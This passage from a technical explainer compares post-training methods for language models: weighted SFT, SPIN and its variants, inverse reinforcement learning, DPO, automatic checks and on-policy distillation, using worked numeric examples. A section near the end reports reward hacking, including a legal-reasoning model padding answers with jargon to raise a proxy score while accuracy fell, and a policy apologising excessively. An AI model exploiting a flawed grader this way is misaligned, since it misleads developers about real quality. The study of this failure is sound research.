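| Equal for all | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| p_0 | (0.08, 0.77, 0.15) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 1 − p_0 | (0.44, 0.33, 0.23) | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| True reward | (0.50, 0.50, 0), or (0, 0.60, 0.40) if swapped | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Weighting by confidence helps if the base model favours good answers over bad ones, and weighting against confidence helps if it favours bad ones, but only the reward helps in both cases. Published methods also differ in which way they weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a derivation from reinforcement learning, as Wu and colleagues do, but weights each example by one minus the model's current probability of success. Shen and colleagues list DFT's weight as 1 − p, although Wu and colleagues use p.

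Shen and colleagues justify token priority partly by gradient starvation, in which easy, common tokens dominate the training signal before the model learns the rare tokens that determine whether its reasoning is correct. They claim that the average gradient per token is much larger for easy tokens. In SFT, however, the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit is larger for hard tokens, with a magnitude of 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Easy tokens could still dominate the total gradient if they outnumbered hard ones by more than 90 to 1. But removing the hard tokens improved results in the cut-off experiment in mathematics, which is evidence against starvation being the main problem there.

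Some weights do not change the target. If a method gives every possible token at a position the same weight, for example because the model is uncertain there, the loss at that position has the same minimum as it would without the weight. The weight affects only how quickly the model learns that position, and which positions it fits better if it cannot fit them all. The minimum moves only if the weights differ between possible tokens at the same position.

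Shen and colleagues also allow negative weights, which push a model away from toxic or false text. If C has a weight of −1 and A and B have a weight of 1, the loss falls without limit as C's probability approaches zero, so training needs some other restraint, such as an anchor. They acknowledge this instability. They also acknowledge that a model can be confident in a falsehood, and that weights based on its confidence then reinforce the error. Weights based on outside evidence, such as labels from a fact-checker or the results of running code, avoid that problem but take more work to obtain.

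Even accurate weights can move a model only a limited distance from the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that SFT weighted by a positive reward fits the data distribution multiplied by the reward, as in the table's last row. It adds that training without negative examples keeps the model close to its data source, which limits progress until the developer samples new answers from the model. In the running example, weighting by reward once raises J from 0.60 to 0.80. Sampling from the new model and weighting again raises it to 0.85.

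## Can comparing the model's answers with demonstrations close the gap?

An SFT dataset contains only answers to imitate. To add examples of what to avoid, a developer can have the model answer the same prompts and treat its answers as worse than the demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) based self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) on this idea in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The method needs no judge and no data beyond the original demonstrations.

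### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT and trains it in rounds. At the start of a round, the current model, p_t, writes an answer y′ to every prompt. A copy of it, p_θ, then learns to separate the demonstrations y from those answers by minimising

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( λ log( p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ) − λ log( p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x) ) ) ], with ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z))

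The trained copy becomes the new p_t, answers the prompts again, and the next round begins.

Each log-ratio measures how much the round has changed an answer's probability, and the loss falls as the demonstration's log-ratio increases relative to that of the model's own answer. Suppose the demonstration is A and the base model wrote B. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of B from 0.6 to 0.5, the loss at λ = 1 falls to 0.35.

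If a round minimises the loss exactly, it ends at

p_(t+1)(y) ∝ p_t(y) × ( p_d(y) / p_t(y) )^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, this is the source. With λ = 2, each round halves the difference in log-odds between the model and the source, so in the running example the expected reward rises from 0.46 to 0.52, 0.56 and 0.58 over three rounds.

The gains also shrank from round to round. Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chatbot dialogues, and reused 50,000 of its prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second added 1.32. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the full dataset added less than one point to the benchmark average. From its second round, SPIN beat a model trained from the same starting point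 on about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had compared.

One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The starting model's answer contained made-up exact percentages, while the demonstration included a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also included a disclaimer about lacking the latest figures, and it described travel in general terms without percentages.

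The starting model had already trained on these demonstrations, so the gains suggest that SFT had left a fitting gap. This evidence is indirect because a benchmark score does not measure how closely a model matches the source of its demonstrations.

### Why SPIN stops at the source

Chen and colleagues prove that if a model already matches the source, another round of training cannot lower the loss. In that case y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the difference between their log-ratios averages zero for any new model. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss cannot fall below ℓ(0), which is the loss when the model stays unchanged. They also prove that if the model does not match the source, training can still lower the loss for a suitable λ, provided that some setting of the parameters matches the source.

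This does not guarantee that SPIN converges for every λ. Each round that minimises the loss exactly multiplies the difference in log-odds by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 0.5 that factor is −1, so the model in the running example would alternate forever between the base distribution and (0.62, 0.29, 0.09). With a smaller λ, the swings would grow. Real training rarely minimises the loss exactly, so it may behave better.

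When SPIN does converge, its expected reward in the example is 0.60, the same as for perfect SFT. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution written by humans limits performance. In their experiments, OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues, so the limit was a chatbot's level. SPIN also treats every demonstration as better than the model's own answer, so like SFT it makes the model worse when the source of the demonstrations is worse than the model.

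### When the signal fades

In later experiments, SPIN's scores could fall again after a few rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran five rounds of SPIN on Mistral-7B and averaged the scores over ten tasks. The average rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 in the third round, then fell to 48.57 by the fifth. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 40.26% in the third round to 34.70% in the fifth, below the starting model's 37.68%.

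They attribute the decline to a vanishing training signal. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is 0.69 whatever the model does. They conclude that any model becomes optimal once the gap closes, but this holds only for identical pairs. When the source gives varied answers, a model that matches it will often write a different answer from the demonstration, and over many such pairs the loss is still lowest at p_d. Noise seems a more likely cause of the decline. Near the target, the useful part of the gradient is close to zero, so with a finite dataset the model mostly learns which of two equally good answers happened to be the demonstration.

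SPACE classifies each answer separately as a demonstration or a generated answer. With equal numbers of both, it estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration as p_θ/(p_θ + p_t). If the same answer appears on both sides, the combined loss is 1.39 when its probability stays the same and 1.50 when its probability doubles, so the loss still favors leaving the probability unchanged. The loss is still minimized when p_θ equals p_d. SPACE's average score rose in every round and reached 52.43. SPACE also avoided making both demonstrations and generated answers less probable, as SPIN had done while widening the gap between them.

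In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues propose T-SPIN, which adds a third answer, written by the model before the first round of training. The loss favours the demonstration over the latest answer and, with a weight of 0.1, the latest answer over the original one. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the signal from the first fades. After two rounds of T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations, the Zephyr-7B model averaged 42.56 over ten tasks, compared with 40.65 for SFT on the same number and 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000. T-SPIN reached 43.47 after five rounds, while SPIN peaked at 41.14.

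T-SPIN matched SFT on average while using a quarter of the data, but two of the ten tasks account for nearly 90% of its improvement over the starting model. Its score rose from 2.76 to 31.08 on following precise instructions and from 25.85 to 40.67 on school mathematics. SFT on the full dataset still scored slightly higher on mathematics (42.25).

T-SPIN also removes p_t from the loss and compares plain log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues made this change because SPIN can give a demonstration a higher score but a lower probability than the model's own answer, which happened for nearly half of the examples they checked. This isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to match the source. In the running example, the source gives B more often than A, so a model that matches it should assign B a higher probability even when the demonstration is A.

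Removing p_t also changes the target distribution. If the model already matched the source, the loss from T-SPIN's main comparison would be lowest when A, B and C were equally likely, a distribution with an expected reward of 0.53. The benchmark gains suggest that training stopped well before this became a problem.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, an older family of methods from robotics and control. These methods set up a game between a reward r and a model p:

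max over r, min over p: E[ r(y) ] − E[ r(y′) ] − ψ(r), with y from p_d and y′ from p

The reward player chooses a reward that is high on demonstrations and low on the model's answers, and the model is trained to produce answers with a high reward. The term ψ limits which rewards are allowed. SPIN needs only one network for both players because, for a given reward, the optimal model is an exponential tilt of the previous model. The reward can therefore be written, up to a constant, as λ log(p_θ/p_t), the expression in SPIN's loss.

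The paper shows that after K rounds, the players' distance from equilibrium is at most of order (D + B) × R²/√K, where R is the largest reward allowed, and D and B limit how far the model and the reward can be from their ideal versions. Running four times as many rounds halves this bound. If the true reward is among those allowed, the bound also limits the fitting gap, because no allowed reward can score the demonstrations above the model's answers by more than this amount. It does not limit the source gap.

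The proof uses a linear version of the loss and assumes that the model can represent the source. It also applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers use the last model. SPIN does not limit R, so its bound could be arbitrarily large. Li and colleagues therefore propose a variant, SPIF, that pushes the scores of demonstrations towards a fixed positive value and those of generated answers towards a fixed negative one. In their experiments, the size of SPIN's gradient fell from about 10,000 to about 0.0001 during training, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100.

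Three models were trained on 50,000 UltraChat examples. The table averages their results over four benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Results for the self-play methods are from after three rounds.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

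SPIN and SFT scored within 0.2 points of each other on all three models, and SPIF scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than SFT. The benchmarks did not include mathematics or instruction following, where SPACE and T-SPIN had made their largest gains.

Adversarial imitation can also minimise the reverse KL divergence from human writers, even though their probabilities for their answers are unknown. Sun explains that a discriminator, a classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's answers, can estimate the ratio of the source's probability to the model's. Answer A has probability 0.3 under the source and 0.1 under the base model, so the ideal discriminator gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is a demonstration.

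Sun expects these methods to suit open-ended tasks with few demonstrations, and SFT to suit closed-ended ones, but offers no experiments. If the model can represent the source, both orders have their minimum at p_d. If the model has to drop an answer, the reverse order favours dropping C, the rarest, which raises the expected reward to 0.75. With the rewards of A and C swapped, dropping C lowers the expected reward to 0.38.

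### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains the demonstrations and trains the model to maximise it. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) does both at once. Its inner problem finds the model that maximises the current reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Its outer problem adjusts the reward to maximise the probability that this model gives the demonstrations.

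With an unrestricted reward, this recovers the source, which is the optimal tilt of the base model for the reward β log(p_d/p_0). The outer problem has the same objective as SFT, so this reward solves it, and the expected reward in the example is again 0.60.

Restricting the reward does change the result. In a small example from the paper, a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the dataset contains one demonstration. After SFT, the model always gives the demonstrated answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the demonstrated answer instead has a probability of exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)). For R = 2β, this is 0.79, and the other two answers have a probability of 0.11 each. The restriction addresses the fitting gap because it prevents the model from overfitting to a small sample.

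One version of the method trains a separate reward model. Another, which needs less compute and includes SPIN as a special case, takes the gradient of the demonstration's log-probability and subtracts the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer. If that answer is sampled from the current model, the subtracted gradient averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. The expected update is then the same as in SFT. Unlike SFT, the implementation applies a logistic loss to the difference and reuses each batch of generated answers for many steps, so any lasting advantage must come from those two changes.

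The version that needs less compute raised a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 59.48 to 61.03 with the best of four schedules, while two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02. A different test gives better evidence that reward learning can extract something extra from demonstrations. Li and colleagues trained small models on only the preferred answers from pairs that people had ranked, then compared the probabilities the models gave to both answers in new pairs. The SFT model gave the rejected answers more probability than the preferred ones, while both reward-learning versions favoured the preferred answers. Li and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and they say it is not clear what the model converges to.

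### Passing the demonstrators

A method can surpass the demonstrators if it optimises the inferred reward more strongly than they did. In the running example, with the reward β log(p_d/p_0), halving the penalty for leaving the base model moves the optimum from the source to (0.62, 0.29, 0.09), with an expected reward of 0.79. One exact round of SPIN at λ = 0.5 reaches the same distribution. In both cases the model moves away from the base model in the direction of the source and goes past it. The source gives A three times as often as the base model does, so the new model gives A even more often than the source.

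But the direction may be wrong. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, the same step gives 0.26, which is worse than both the source and the base model. Going further than the demonstrators helps only if the differences between their answers and the base model's are also what make their answers better.

*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes DITTO, a method meant to make a model outperform its demonstrator with fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO ranks the demonstrations above everything the model writes, and answers from later rounds above those from earlier ones, then trains the model on the resulting pairs. In theory, whether the model can outperform the demonstrator depends on how accurate the inferred reward is. Suppose the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward for every answer. A model that optimises it then falls at most 2ε short of the best possible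 true reward, because the inferred reward can overrate the chosen answers by at most ε and underrate the best ones by at most ε. The trained model therefore beats the demonstrators whenever they fall short of the optimum by more than 2ε.

Always giving A would earn 0.40 more than the source in the running example, so an error below 0.20 is enough. But demonstrations alone cannot show how large the error is, because a consistent mistake looks the same in the data as a deliberate choice. DITTO's rankings cannot show this either, since they are based on the assumption that the demonstrations are better. DITTO's reported win rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than those of SFT, prompting with examples and other self-play methods. This is good evidence that DITTO learns well from a few examples, but beating other training methods is easier than beating the demonstrators.

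Another way past the ceiling is to replace the fixed demonstrations with a target that changes as the model improves. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work, as does *SPACE*. Li and colleagues extend their analysis of self-play to existing online methods in which a judge compares the model's own answers and training favours the winners. Suppose a model that matches the source writes two answers to each prompt and a correct judge picks the better one. The winners have the distribution (0.51, 0.45, 0.04) and an expected reward of 0.78. Once the model matches the winners, a second round raises the expected reward to 0.90.

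The table compares these targets after one step from the source or, for the inferred reward, one optimisation from the base model.

| Method | Target over A, B, C | Expected reward J | J with the rewards of A and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN (λ above 0.5), SPACE or SPIF | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Inferred reward with half the penalty | (0.62, 0.29, 0.09) | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Better of two answers, chosen by a correct judge | (0.51, 0.45, 0.04), or (0.09, 0.55, 0.36) if swapped | 0.78 | 0.69 |

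SPACE and SPIF may bring a model closer to its source than SPIN does, but they cannot make up for poor demonstrations. The inferred reward can improve on the demonstrations or exaggerate their faults. Only the judge improves on the source under both sets of rewards, because it alone adds information about which answers are good.

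## What changes when the model's own answers are graded?

Grading a model's own answers adds information about quality that demonstrations lack. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the optimiser changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to the score minus a baseline, such as the average score.

In the running example, the base model's average reward is 0.46. Relative to this baseline, A scores 0.54 higher, B 0.14 higher and C 0.46 lower. Multiplying each difference by how often the model writes that answer gives the average first update to the logits, which is proportional to (0.054, 0.084, −0.138). Although A is better, B's logit rises faster at first because the model writes B six times as often as A.

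The grades can come from a reward model trained on people's preferences, from a program that checks answers, or from a stronger model that scores every token. The table shows where each kind of training would end up in the example, with SFT for comparison.

| Source of the training signal | Target distribution | A, B, C | Expected reward J | What separates the target from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
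| Accurate reward model, β = 0.2 | Base model tilted by the learned reward | (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | 0.81 | Mistakes by the raters and the reward model |
| Check that rejects only C, very small β | Base model restricted to passing answers | (0.14, 0.86, 0) | 0.66 | Qualities that the check ignores |
| Teacher that mostly gives A | The teacher's distribution | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.78 | The teacher's faults |
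| The writers' answers (SFT) | The source | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.60 | The writers' faults |

### Rewards learned from preferences

To train a reward model, developers usually have a fine-tuned model write two answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

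With the true rewards in the example, people would prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 73% of the time. Training infers rewards from such choices by adjusting the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The choices determine only differences in reward, which are all the exponential tilt depends on.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the penalised objective using the learned reward instead of the true one, so its target is the tilt for the learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives two common explanations of why the learned reward may be inaccurate. The policy can move towards answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the scores are unreliable, or the reward model can learn to favour a feature that merely accompanies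 good answers, such as length.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same tilt without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the tilt and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log( p*(y) / p_0(y) ) + β × log Z

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Putting p_θ in place of p* and substituting into the reward model's loss gives

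L(θ) = −log σ( β log( p_θ(y_w) / p_0(y_w) ) − β log( p_θ(y_l) / p_0(y_l) ) )

This is SPIN's loss, except that it uses a real preference instead of assuming the demonstration is better. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest when the log-odds of A against B have risen by 0.4/β. At β = 0.2, this multiplies the odds by 7.39, from 1/6 to about 1.23, the same ratio as in the exponential tilt.

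The derivation requires comparisons that connect all the answers the model might give, and a fixed set of pairs may not do so. If the dataset compares only A with B, the loss fixes the ratio of A to B but puts no limit on C. Probabilities for A, B and C of (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) and (0.055, 0.045, 0.90) both minimise the loss, but their expected rewards are 0.81 and 0.08. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has some protection against the second outcome because it measures the penalty on answers the model currently writes, so the penalty would rise if C became common. DPO compares the model with p_0 only on the answers in the dataset.

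Another difficulty is that most pairs have only one label. A single vote for A over B looks like a 100% preference, so the loss keeps falling as the odds of A against B grow without limit. A variant of DPO called IPO aims for a fixed margin instead.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adds that DPO's objective can improve while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls even more. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has usually been trained with SFT on the preferred answers, so almost any change from that model lowers the answers' average log-probability. In their experiments, quality rose at first as that average fell, and declined only later.

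These experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, allowing more divergence from the reference model raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Runs that allowed a lot of divergence often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The largest model was less prone to this decline than the smallest, and with IPO it showed little or none.

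Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how often the trained model ranked preference pairs correctly and how good its summaries were. A developer who uses DPO therefore needs to judge new answers from the model during training rather than rely on its accuracy on the collected pairs.

### Automatic checks

A program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests, and award 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, without a reward model. But these checks measure quality incompletely. The one in the table does not distinguish A from B, and a check on the final number also passes a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. If no attempt passes, there is nothing to reinforce, so an answer outside the model's accessible support remains out of reach unless another source supplies it.

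Unlike SFT, this kind of training lets the model learn from failures, but reusing old failures is risky. If a developer keeps training the model to make a fixed set of wrong answers less probable, the objective can improve without limit, as with negative token weights, and the training eventually damages the model. This does not happen when the model writes fresh answers, because it soon stops producing the wrong ones and training no longer pushes their probability down.

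*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* imitates that effect. It gives correct answers their full weight, as in SFT, and multiplies the update for a wrong answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was written, capped at 1. A wrong answer whose probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.03 counts for a tenth as much. In a test on school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, the uncorrected method made the model much worse as its distribution moved away from the one that produced the data. DPO did better but fell well short of the tapered method.

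### A teacher that scores each token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies its own distribution over the next token at every position. Training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. With the reverse KL divergence, which DeepSeek uses for its expert models, this is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, since for any student distribution q

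−KL(q || p_T) = E[ log( p_T(y) / p_0(y) ) ] − KL(q || p_0), with y from q

Here p_T is the teacher's distribution. The right side is the penalised objective with β = 1 and a reward of log(p_T/p_0), and its optimum is p_T. If the teacher had the same distribution as the writers, on-policy distillation would have the same target as SFT. It would still differ from SFT by training the student on its own text, which addresses exposure bias.

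*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) argues that where the training states come from matters as much as the form of the loss, where a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. SFT takes its states from a dataset, whereas reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation take theirs from the model being trained.

Nie tested the idea in May 2026 on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with school mathematics as the target task. Nie used TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, to measure what the model forgot. One SFT run used mild settings. A second, "stress" run used five passes through the data and a high learning rate to provoke forgetting. Both SFT models then served as teachers.

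| Training | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Stress SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Distillation from the stress SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student of the stress model beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie argues that the teacher still gives useful local guidance but tends to reach bad states when it writes, and that the student avoids them by writing its own answers. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the student copied the teacher only partly. That would explain why it scored between the base model and the teacher on TruthfulQA and MMLU. It explains the mathematics score less easily, since the student scored higher than both, but the margin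 over the base model was under two points.

Isolating the effect of states would require training another student on the same teacher's continuations of text from the dataset, and the reported runs do not include that comparison. Mild SFT also matched the best other method in mathematics and caused almost no forgetting, so training on outside text was not harmful in itself.

In the successful distillation runs, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text, and the student learned them with the ordinary SFT loss. These runs did not score each token either. When Nie trained the student only to match the teacher's next-token distributions, accuracy in mathematics fell to 4.0%. DeepSeek's use of token-level distillation suggests that the problem was with the small experiment rather than the approach. None of the runs used a teacher much stronger than the student, although learning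 from a stronger model is the usual reason for distilling.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader removes the writers' faults from the target but adds its own. Suppose a reward model scores A and B correctly at 1 and 0.6 but gives the worthless C a score of 1.2. With β = 0.2, the tilt becomes about (0.10, 0.08, 0.82), and its true expected reward is 0.15. This is far below the 0.60 from perfect SFT and even below the base model's 0.46, although the grader's scores would show a large improvement.

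Smaller errors do less damage. At the same β, the grader could score C as high as 0.70 before the tilt became worse than perfect SFT. Some errors do no damage at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a grader that is wrong by the same amount on every answer still ranks them perfectly, so the damage depends on which behaviours the error favours. Overrating A at 1.4 would even help here, raising the true expected reward from 0.81 to 0.96.

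The worst grading errors may be on answers too rare to notice beforehand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case in which the reward looks informative on the base model's ordinary answers, but a rare, poor answer has the highest score. The same happens in the running example if we add a fourth answer, D, with a base probability of 0.001 taken from C. D is worthless, but the grader gives it a score of 2 while scoring the other answers correctly.

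| Penalty β | Probability of D | Average score from the grader | True expected reward J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 0.005 |

As β falls, the true reward rises and then collapses, while the grader's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The true reward can also fall from the start, as it did when the error concerned C, which was already common.

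#### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

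They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and falls back to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

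Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It only kept the model from moving as far, much as stopping training early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. So in practice β may mainly limit how heavily training relies on the grader.

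Simple random noise in the proxy scores does not explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score should rise, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that it fell, so either the noise had a different form or the proxies had systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

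How far can more comparisons push back the peak? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation s:

gain in gold reward ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2πM) ) )

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and π is the probability that an answer in the dataset is relevant to a new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the possible gain grows slowly with M. Even if every answer is relevant (π = 1), a gain of four standard deviations takes at least 1,500 comparisons, and a gain of six takes at least 33 million. The formula also suggests setting the penalty so that the permitted divergence grows with the logarithm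 of M.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak. It was stronger for larger proxies with noiseless labels. The evidence that growth is slow is much clearer, because curves proportional to M or √M fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

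Over-optimisation in recent training runs can be severe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The fully trained model wrote 86 more words per answer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which led the policy to apologise more and more until training collapsed.

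Better graders help, but they do not remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also cites a study in which reward models that reason before scoring did better than ordinary ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. As with DPO, accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how a grader will perform under optimisation.

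### Combining SFT with preference training

SFT and preference training can undo each other's effects. In the example, accurate preference training with β = 0.2 brings the base model to an expected reward of 0.81. If SFT on the writers' answers then continues until its loss reaches the minimum, the model matches the source and its expected reward is 0.60, regardless of what it learned before.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this for DPO followed by SFT. They measure a model by a weighted sum of its two losses:

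λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

For a simplified softmax model, they show that there are datasets on which the sequence stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible sum, for any λ between 0 and 1 and however long both stages run. The theorem does not establish this for every dataset, and there would be no conflict if both losses had the same minimum. It also concerns losses rather than answer quality, and most developers use the opposite order. It is most relevant to a developer who fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations.

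Their remedy, ALRIGHT, chooses at random which loss to use at each step, picking DPO with probability λ. On average, each step follows the weighted sum of the losses, and the excess loss shrinks at a rate of log T/√T over T steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces that bound by a factor of about seven. A variant, MAXRIGHT, instead updates on whichever weighted loss is further from its minimum.

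GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answers of a sequentially trained Llama3-8B to the dataset's own answers 57% to 66% of the time, depending on how the training was divided. ALRIGHT reached 86% to 88% and MAXRIGHT 84% to 87%. Scores on general knowledge differed by at most three points. Computing both losses at every step worked about as well as alternating but took up to 58% longer. The gains in preference are large, but they come from one pair of datasets. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, report that their own attempts to train on both objectives together failed.

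#### The case for SFT as a first stage

When SFT comes first and its result becomes the reference model, the later tilt starts from a better distribution. In the example, applying accurate rewards with β = 0.2 to the source instead of the base model gives (0.813, 0.183, 0.004) and raises the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.92. Even with the faulty grader that scores C at 1.2, the expected reward rises from 0.15 to 0.37, because SFT has made C rarer. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, so that the demonstrations are worse than the base model's answers, starting with SFT lowers the final reward only from 0.91 to 0.89, because accurate grading corrects most of the harm.

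These gains depend on changing the reference model. If the penalty still uses the original base model as its reference, SFT does not alter the target but can make it easier to reach. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning failed on the card game until SFT had taught the model a format the checker could read. Li and Liu expect SFT to have much the same effect as preference training on behaviour that demonstrations already cover well, such as formatting.

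The first stage, SFT, may not need many steps or a high learning rate. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran DPO from several points during SFT on 200,000 dialogues. The results improved quickly with more SFT, then levelled off after about 150 steps, roughly a tenth of one pass through the data. When they lowered the SFT learning rate and kept the DPO settings the same, the win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges answers to instructions.

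A better SFT model was not always a better starting point for DPO. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of SFT that restrains how far the model moves from its reference. It lowered the Llama model's win rate after SFT from 6.3% to 5.1% but raised the rate after DPO from 19.4% to 20.1%. The gain after DPO is small, but Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, so it may be better to choose an SFT checkpoint by how well it does after preference training.
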